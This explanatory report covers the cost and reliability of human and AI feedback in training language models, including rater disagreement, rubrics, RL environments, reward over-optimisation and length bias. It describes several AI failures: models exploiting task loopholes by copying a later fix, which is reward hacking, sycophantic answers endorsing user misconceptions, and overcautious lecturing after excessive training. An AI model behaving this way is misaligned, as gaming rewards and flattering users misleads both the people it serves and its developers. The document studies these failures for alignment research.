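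Higher pay doesn't make the work secure. 凤凰网's Chinese report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows Katya, a writer who lost her marketing work to AI. She found Mercor through an advertisement offering $45 an hour or more. Two days after she started, the project was paused, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it had been cancelled. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Mercor's next offer gave her 45 minutes' notice of an induction on a Sunday evening, and she accepted.

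### Asking only where the answer is uncertain

Asking only about pairs on which several reward models disagree, known as active querying, saves raters' time. The expected value of a judgement, in bits, is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is the information in a yes-or-no answer, as before. Suppose three reward models predict the chance that a rater will prefer answer A:

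| Pair | Predictions | Average | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 90%, 50%, 10% | 50% | 0.35 bits |
| Models agree on a toss-up | 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Models agree on a winner | 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | 0 |

The first two pairs look equally uncertain on average. But all three reward models predict that raters will split evenly on the second, so only a judgement on the first would help the developer decide which model to trust.

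If a developer had people judge only the most informative fifth of the 100,000 pairs, the bill at $50 an hour would fall from $417,000 to $83,000, or to $167,000 if those pairs took twice as long to judge, as difficult ones may. Selecting pairs on which the reward models disagree can't find mistakes that all the models share. It also favors unusual pairs, which makes the collection unrepresentative. Christiano and colleagues selected clips this way in 2017 and found that on some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random.

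Kaufmann and colleagues describe other ways to get more from each judgement, such as reusing preference data from earlier tasks so that training a reward model for a new task takes fewer human judgements. This works only to the extent that people want similar things in the old and new tasks.

### Having a model do the judging

AI feedback replaces the rater with a model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers wrote 16 principles in plain language, such as asking for the less harmful response, and used them in two stages:

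1. A chat model answered a prompt designed to provoke harmful output. It then criticised its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it. The researchers repeated this several times and fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.
2. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. Another model judged which one better followed a principle, and the researchers trained a reward model on these judgements and used it for reinforcement learning.

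In the second stage, the researchers recorded the judge's probabilities instead of just its choice. If the judge gave answer A an 80% chance of being better, the reward model learned from the 80%, which carries more information than the choice alone. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities became so extreme that the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%.

The judge supplied 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. At five minutes per comparison and $15 an hour, human raters would have cost about $229,000. Human evaluators found the new model less harmful than earlier ones trained on human judgements of harm. It also explained its objections more often instead of evading the question. With too much training, it began to lecture users and add stock phrases of reassurance.

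People were still involved in the process. The researchers wrote the principles, other people wrote more than 42,000 of the provocative prompts, and raters supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. People now expressed their judgement about harm through the wording of the principles instead of by assessing individual answers.

Google researchers compared human and AI feedback more directly in *RLAIF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). They had a language model choose between pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results, since such judges can favour whichever answer comes first. They trained one model on these judgements and another on human ones. Human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. When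 evaluators compared the two directly, they preferred each half the time. In a test of harmlessness in dialogue, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless from a model trained with AI feedback and 76% from one trained with human feedback.

A judgement cost about 6 cents from a model and 67 cents from a person, according to one estimate based on list prices at the time. The gap is probably wider for longer tasks. At $15 per million tokens, a model can read and judge a 2,000-token comparison for 3 cents, whereas five minutes of a person's time at $50 an hour costs $4.17. Some datasets exist only because model judgements are so much cheaper. At these rates, judging the 26 million pairs behind the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models would cost about $108 million with people and $780,000 with a model.

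More recent comparisons favour a mixture of human and AI judgements. For *Hybrid Preferences* (2025), Miranda, Wang and colleagues collected both kinds on 10,000 pairs and trained a program to decide which pairs to send to people. Reward models trained on the mixture scored 7 to 13 percentage points higher on RewardBench than those trained on either source alone. Human judgement helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues had a model label all the data, then had people correct the labels that looked most doubtful. This matched the results of full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human work.

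In Anthropic's test of command approval, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did, but people had first decided which commands counted as dangerous. A model can apply a standard cheaply and consistently over long periods, but its agreement with the standard doesn't show that the standard is good.

### Rubrics that experts write once

A general principle such as "be less harmful" does little to help a judge assess a tax return. For specialised work, developers pay experts to write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. A rubric for the wedding note might award five points for declining clearly and three for saying something warm about the couple, and deduct two for apologising more than once. A model then checks each new draft against the list.

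On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed it. 凤凰网 attributes the demand for this work to the limits of ordinary ratings, which had produced chatbots that sounded clever but weren't reliable enough to be useful. A program can check whether code runs, but no objective test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write one.

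A rubric saves money because it can be reused. Suppose a lawyer earning $150 an hour spends three hours writing a rubric for one legal question, at a cost of $450. If a model makes 64 attempts at the question in each of five training runs, the rubric is used 320 times, which comes to $1.41 per attempt plus the small cost of running the grading model. Having the lawyer spend half an hour reading each attempt would cost $24,000.

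*HealthBench* (2025) is OpenAI's test of how chatbots handle medical conversations. For its 5,000 conversations, 262 doctors helped write 48,562 criteria. A model grades responses against these criteria, so OpenAI can test every new chatbot without more work from the doctors.

A rubric covers only what its author thought of. For example, a wedding note that mentions the groom's previous marriage could earn full marks from a grading model if no criterion rules it out, though a human rater would reject it. Rubrics also give more weight to qualities that can be checked item by item than to those that depend on the whole text, such as whether an argument is convincing.

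### Rewards from automatic checks

With verifiable rewards, a program checks each attempt in place of a human rater and applies the same standard every time. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that reinforcement learning for language models has worked best in areas such as code and mathematics, where success is clearly defined.

Developers have since extended the method to office work by building reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and graders. A model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat on a copy of a booking site or build a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over a year.

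| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000 |
| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |

Most of this money pays for human skill. Tasks must be hard for the model but not impossible, because GRPO and similar methods train it on differences between its attempts, and it learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Barber and Denain's sources wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success. If a model never succeeds, the developer may need another person to attempt the task without seeing the answer, to check that it can be done.

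People also have to look for loopholes. A model asked to fix a bug might copy the finished repair from a later version of the code that the task's builder forgot to remove. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to close such gaps. Even a sound test measures only part of what people want. Several programs may pass the same tests, but an experienced engineer would still prefer the one that is easiest to maintain.

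Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should spend more on each task. An attempt that uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million costs $7.50. A batch of 64 attempts costs $480, and using the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on the task could waste a larger sum on computing. Mechanize builds such tasks, so it benefits if developers agree. A company that runs its own models may pay less per token, but the argument holds even at half the price. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues spent more on human feedback than on computing. Now, a task that an expert spends a day on may cost less than the attempts at it.

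Principles, rubrics and tests let a small amount of human judgement decide many scores, so a single mistake in one of them can affect many scores too. A rater who misreads one pair affects one comparison in 100,000. If one of the 16 principles in *Constitutional AI* had been badly worded, it could have affected about 11,000 comparisons, and a faulty test in Mechanize's example would give wrong scores in up to 320 attempts. These mistakes are also cheaper to fix, because a developer can rewrite the principle or test and run the grading again without hiring thousands of raters. But someone still has to read enough of the model's work to notice wrong scores.

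## How inconsistent human judgements are and what can be done

People who check a model's work often disagree about it, and the same person may judge it differently a few days later. Researchers usually measure this with the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. Two people who choose at random between two answers agree 50% of the time. If they can also declare a tie and choose each of the three options equally often, they agree 33% of the time.

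Studies have measured the consistency of human judgements on many kinds of task. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained experts with members of the public and let both groups declare ties. *TaP* (2025) checked 300 pairs from a collection built for training. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had people with at least a master's degree compare long research reports. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked which of two arguments was more persuasive. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had 50 people re-judge pairs from Anthropic's 2022 chat collection.

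| What people judged | Year | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chat answers, researchers against raters | 2022 | 63% | 50% |
| Chat answers in Safe RLHF, overall preference | 2023 | 62% | 50% |
| Chat answers, experts against the public | 2024 | 70% | 33% |
| Pairs built for training | 2025 | Almost 80% | 50% |
| Research reports | 2026 | 71% | 50% |
| Persuasive arguments | 2026 | 56% | 50% |
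| Anthropic's chat answers, new raters against the old labels | 2026 | 56% | 50% |

The tasks differ too much to show a trend. Agreement depends partly on how close the two options are, and Lv and colleagues removed weak reports, which left their experts with hard choices.

Kappa is a measure that corrects for chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa is 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.43 for the research reports and 0.12 for the persuasive arguments. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two widely used collections with several raters per pair. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's, even without counting pairs on which nobody had a strong preference.

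### Four causes

Some disagreements result from careless mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a chatbot that repeated the user's prompt word for word. The same rater scored this response 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another, probably because they hadn't read it carefully the first time. Zhang and colleagues found that errors in the answers, which raters can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

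Other raters have no real opinion but have to answer anyway. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Wu had people pick the better of two chatbot answers, then sometimes showed them the other one as their choice and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of 200 swaps. One person, who had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star, was shown one that called Lucifer a planet and praised it as specific and accurate. The test shows that a fluent justification is weak evidence of a preference, but it doesn't prove that people had no preference, because they can forget a choice they had good reasons for.

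Raters may also read the task differently. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes what such a server does, and another displays a command prompt and waits for input. Both answers reflect reasonable readings of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in about a fifth of the disagreements in each collection.

Finally, people can disagree because they want different things, such as longer or shorter answers. Asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one chatbot wrote 356 words and another 53. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Some disagreements were about values, such as whether a chatbot should describe acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet or object to the idea. A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages for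 all causes add up to more than 100.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes. But each person in their data judged a pair only once, so the data can't distinguish lasting preferences from passing ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side only 68% of the time. If each person had a fixed preference but reported the opposite one time in five, they would agree with themselves 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Two people with identical preferences would also agree only 68% of the time. Much of the disagreement in the table could therefore arise without any difference in values, although the tasks differ.

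### When one rater gives two different scores

In a 2026 ICML paper, Ghafouri and colleagues examined this instability in two collections of human ratings: PRISM, in which people score chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which they score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They used a program to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person's own scores.

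| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |

The two percentages for PRISM differ so much presumably because some people contributed many more pairs than others.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person gave an identical prompt and answer scores that differed by 15 to 90 points. Based on the content, the researchers attributed 25 of these to the rater having no opinion. For example, one rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 points on three occasions. Another 14 were judgements that people seemed to have formed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a rater could see as balanced one day and evasive the next. Four were slips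 or confusion about the task, and one seemed to be a real opinion that hadn't settled.

The PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, rated by 100 people. In four of the pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, so some of the differences in scores may be reasonable. In the other three pairs, which had the same meaning in different words, 29% of the score differences exceeded 15 points and 17% exceeded 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in other technical language.

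When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority judgement of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half. Keeping everyone therefore made the collection's harm judgements more permissive, because the inconsistency didn't cancel out.

This doesn't establish that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who scores nearly every dangerous prompt at 100 can't have large gaps between scores, so a test of consistency tends to favour strict raters. Removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so developers can't easily screen for inconsistency when hiring. They leave open whether filtering leads to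 a better reward model.

### Raters who don't do the work

Some bad judgements are deliberate. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that companies had dismissed several contractors on OpenAI projects for letting AI do their work. One contractor said this happened "all the time". According to an internal document, reviewers should judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work and not use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule against using AI.

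Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or picked the worst answer on purpose. Suppose honest raters choose the better answer 80% of the time. If a tenth of all raters choose at random, the share of correct choices falls to 77%. If that tenth instead tries to choose the worse answer and is equally good at spotting it, the share falls to 74%. Most labels are still correct, but a pair of answers judged only by someone trying to pick the worse one probably has the wrong label.

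Secret use of AI by contractors is harder to detect through disagreement. *TaP* found that AI judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, so contractors who all consult chatbots could agree more often than honest ones and look more reliable.

Wu measured how wrong labels affect training by deliberately reversing some of them. Reversing 10% lowered a reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving at 16% wrong labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful, since a developer can offset it with a smaller KL penalty.

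Which labels were wrong mattered more. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in score nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. People are least sure about close pairs, but undecided raters would still get about half of them right by chance, so real data should suffer less than this test suggests.

### When more raters help

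If one answer really is better and raters make mistakes independently, a majority vote is more accurate than a single rater. For three raters who are each right with probability *p*,

chance of a correct majority = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

At *p* = 0.7, this comes to 78%. The improvement is much smaller if raters share some errors. In the last column below, all raters are wrong on a fifth of the pairs, and each is right 87.5% of the time on the rest, so a single rater is still right 70% of the time overall.

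| Number of raters | Correct majority, independent errors | Correct majority, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | 80% |

The figures in the last column cannot exceed 80%, however many raters vote. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, adding raters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

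A majority vote can be useful even when raters often disagree. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on only 58% of pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, two people agreed on the more persuasive argument 56% of the time, but an AI judge matched the majority's choice 72% of the time, which suggests that the majority's choices were more predictable than individual people's.

Averaging raters' judgements works best against accidental errors. When raters have no opinion, their votes tend towards an even split, which is informative if the developer records it as a tie. When they interpret the question differently or want different things, the vote shows only which group was larger.

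### When a vote hides what people want

Suppose three raters rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Giving each answer a single score cannot represent this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three answers the same score and predict an even split for every pair, although each vote was 2 to 1.

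A vote also doesn't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 60 users value a short answer at 0.6 and a long one at 0.5, while 40 users value the short answer at 0 and the long one at 1. If everyone votes for the answer they value more, the short one wins 60 to 40, but its average value is 0.36, compared with 0.70 for the long one.

People's uncertainty can reveal some of this difference. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores equal to that person's own values multiplied by *s*, which measures how sharply people distinguish between values. At *s* = 5, each of the 60 users chooses the short answer only 62% of the time, because they barely care, while the other 40 almost always choose the long one. The long answer then wins 62% of comparisons. At *s* = 50, the 60 users almost always choose the short answer, and the long answer wins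 only 40% of comparisons.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much value this loss of information can cost. They define distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a training method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. They proved that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

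(*s* / 2) × (1 + e^−*s*) / (1 − e^−*s*)

even with unlimited data.

| *s* | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion a method can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. At *s* = 5, suppose 1% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 99% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at about 0.004. With these values, every comparison splits 50–50. Averaged over all users, the special answer is worth about 2.5 times as much as any other, but a developer can't tell from the comparisons which answer it is.

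Nash learning from human feedback matches this limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average, instead of giving each answer a score. For the cycle above, it would give A, B and C a third of the time each. RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees. For large *s*, their distortion is at least about twice the limit, and it can grow exponentially with *s* when training must also keep the model close to the reference model.

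The exponential case can favour a tiny minority over the majority. Suppose raters mostly compare answers A and B with a popular third answer, C, and rarely with each other. A few people who love B can help it beat C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher score than A, even though most people prefer A. If the reference model almost never produces C, the KL penalty effectively rules C out, and training favours B over A.

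These results assume that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and can be added up across people, that all users share the same *s*, and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The exponential example also requires the mix of answers that raters compare to be very different from the mix the reference model writes. Developers often collect comparisons of their own model's answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the two mixes are the same.

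### Giving reliable raters more weight

Developers can try to give less influence to raters who make more mistakes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method for this called RGPO. It starts with a guess at the true preference for each pair of responses, estimates how often each rater reports it correctly, and uses those estimates to improve the guess. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. With five equally reliable raters, a 3–2 split counts about 58% as much as a unanimous vote.

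The average reliability of MultiPref's 227 raters was 0.646 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the lowest estimates were for raters who had judged too few pairs for their reliability to be measured well. RGPO classified 29% of pairs as ties and left them out of training. Simple averaging classified 12% as ties.

On MultiPref, adding RGPO to DPO raised a Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark, from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered a Qwen model's from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest improvement was on HelpSteer2 with SimPO, a method related to DPO, where Llama's rate rose from 6.1% to 26.1%. That was still below the 36.9% it had before any of this training. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers had to treat all judgements in the same position as one person's.

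RGPO addresses slips and random choices, but it can make real differences in values harder to see. It assumes that each pair has one true preference. Suppose 70 raters always prefer short answers and 30 always prefer long ones. Nobody has made a mistake, but RGPO would rate the 30 as unreliable because they keep disagreeing with the majority.

Another method can go further and count such a minority's votes for the other side. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a trust value, and if it becomes negative, training reverses that person's choices. This is useful against a saboteur who consistently picks the worst answer. In simulated tests where reliable raters were in the majority, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. But with the 100 raters above, it could make a 70–30 split over length look unanimous.

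### Keeping the disagreement

A reward model can also predict how much raters will disagree, but Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary reward models do this badly. One trained on HelpSteer2's averaged scores predicted a gap of 1.57 points between two answers when raters agreed on which was better, and still predicted a gap of 1.34 when they were strongly divided.

The researchers then trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each answer. On MultiPref, this left accuracy unchanged at 66% but helped to identify pairs of answers that divided raters. Given one pair that strongly divided raters and one on which they agreed, the new model ranked the divided pair as more contentious 62% of the time, compared with 46% for an ordinary model. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the new model's rankings are useful but far from reliable.

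This approach keeps minority views visible, but careless raters, an ambiguous prompt and a clash of values can all produce the same wide range of scores, so a developer may mistake noise for diversity. A developer who identifies the cause correctly still has to decide what the model should do. The model could ask the user what they meant, but automatic judges often penalise that. Among the most divisive prompts in the WildBench benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found six ambiguous ones where a model had asked for clarification, and its response lost in five.

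### Separate models for groups

If users want different things, a developer can give different users different answers. Suppose half of all users value answer A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half the reverse. Any policy that treats all users alike delivers an average value of 0.5, while one that chooses the answer based on each user's group can deliver 1.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extended Nash learning to groups that may overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. For the worst-served group, distortion was 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.08 with the extended version. Both figures are far below the theoretical worst cases for large *s*, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all the answers a chatbot could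 write.

The developer has to name the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. A developer who samples users at random also needs about 100 times as many comparisons to measure the preferences of a group that makes up 1% of users as precisely as those of the whole population. People who differ from the rest of their group can still be outvoted within it.

Tailoring answers to individuals avoids sorting people into named groups, but people may not prefer the tailored answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 821 usable judgements from 87 people, who compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person. With ordinary instructions, people preferred that answer 38.7% of the time and the one without personal information 41.9% of the time, and rated the rest about equal. When the instructions encouraged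 the chatbot to use personal details wherever possible, preference for the personalised answer fell to 34.6% and preference for the other rose to 49.3%. If a person's choices also change from one day to the next, a model tailored to them may reflect a passing mood.

### Asking again

Asking a person the same question again can show whether they have a stable preference for a model to learn. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called one answer "much better" chose the same answer again 74% of the time, compared with 59% for "slightly better". With only 75 comparisons, chance could explain the difference, but the researchers cited it as a reason to train and test their reward model only on clear preferences. This discards any mild preferences that were real.

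Rewording a question tests whether raters respond to its meaning or its wording, but it doesn't identify raters who consistently interpret "helpful" in their own way. To find them, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they understood the task, or testing statistically whether the same question works differently in different groups.

Developers can check consistency by repeating only a sample of the comparisons. If 100,000 comparisons cost $417,000, repeating 2,000 of them would add about $8,300. Developers can also let raters say they have no opinion. When survey researchers added "I don't know" as an answer option, the distribution of the other answers changed greatly.

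## How raters' errors become the system's errors

Consistency checks can't reveal a bias that most raters share, because those raters agree with themselves and with each other. The model then learns the bias in training and can show it much more strongly than the raters did.

### Random error and shared bias

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. In 100 comparisons, chance typically shifts that percentage by about 5 points, enough to hide the bias. In 10,000 comparisons, the shift is only 0.5 points. Collecting more data reduces the random error but not the bias, so the reward model learns the bias more precisely.

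By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55% preference is a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.2. If the reference model writes both answers equally often, the formula for the best probabilities multiplies the odds of the longer one by e^(0.2/β):

| β | How often the trained model writes the longer answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' preference. At 0.05, the value that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries, the model shows almost every time a bias that is hard to notice in any one rater. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, but it moves the model in the same direction.

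### How a slight preference for length grows

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) traced this process through three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, raters compared answers to open-ended questions. The second set used votes on the technical question site Stack Exchange, and the third, RLCD, used dialogues and preferences that a language model generated. The researchers trained a reward model on each set, then used PPO to train a language model with 7 billion weights.

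| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in score not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The researchers calculated the last row by comparing the scores of answers of similar length from before and after PPO. For WebGPT, these scores were almost the same, so nearly all of the improvement came from writing longer answers. The answers that raters had compared averaged 169 tokens, and the trained model's were over a third longer.

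The reward model had learned little beyond a preference for longer answers. It predicted 61.5% of WebGPT's comparisons correctly, while always picking the longer answer would have got 55.7% right. It gave the two answers in most training pairs nearly equal scores, and its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, whether or not the raters had.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a set length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the model before PPO 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used. The judges may themselves favour longer answers. But training with the length formula also beat picking the longest of eight answers, even though the answers picked were longer still, so PPO must have changed more than length. The researchers suspect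 that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, so it added description to reach the set length.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that the preferred answers were generally longer in 14 widely used collections. Some of this may be sound judgement, since a fuller answer can contain more evidence, but it is an error to favour a longer answer when the extra sentences add nothing. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove the link between length and score but leaves open whether people's real preferences are independent of length.

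### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers would need a huge number of human judgements at every stage of training to see where a rising score stops reflecting quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights from the InstructGPT project. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then selected answers with high proxy scores, or trained a model to produce them, and checked the results with the gold model.

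They raised the proxy's score either by reinforcement learning with PPO or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which a model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, measured from a starting value of zero, followed these curves:

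best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × ln *d*)

The numbers *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, *a* measures how fast quality improves at first, and *b* measures how fast the proxy's errors erode that improvement. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the gold score is *a*²/(4*b*). For this method, the KL divergence is exactly ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

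With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, chosen for illustration, the peak is at *d* = 2:

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives about the same quality as choosing from four. Halving *b* would move the peak to *d* = 4 and double its height.

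One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it gave its top score, 0.90, to a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, and scored the sponge 0.23. The gold model scored the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

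As the proxies' size increased from 3 million to 3 billion weights, *b* fell smoothly and the peak gold score rose. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't. The size of the language model mattered less. One with 6 billion weights gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

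Gao and colleagues describe two main ways in which a proxy can go wrong. First, its scores contain noise, so picking the highest score partly selects outputs whose scores are too high by chance. If noise and real quality vary equally, only half of any gain in score is real, but noise alone would never make quality fall. That requires the second kind of error, which grows as the outputs become less like the training data. For example, a proxy that prefers longer answers may keep rewarding length as answers get ever longer.

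The proxies went wrong even though the gold model, which served as their rater, was correct by definition and made no random mistakes or misunderstandings. Real raters add their own errors, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their experiment can't measure.

Later studies found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) showed that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4 judges quality, so these methods over-optimise even without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula, which also accounts for the amount of preference data, explained 97 to 99% of the variation in results. Both studies again used a model in place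 of human raters. There is less evidence from human raters, but the summaries produced by Stiennon and colleagues' model got worse with heavy training in the same way.

### Sycophancy in preference data

Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested for this bias in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but raters also rewarded truthfulness.

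The researchers then tested whether a reward model would prefer a convincing falsehood to the truth. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, had a model write many answers agreeing with the user, and used a reward model to pick the best one. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred the selected answers to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false answer 45% of the time.

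Human raters also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They hadn't written the prompts and had no reason to defend the misconceptions, and the researchers didn't let them look anything up. Some of their mistakes therefore came from ignorance rather than a taste for flattery.

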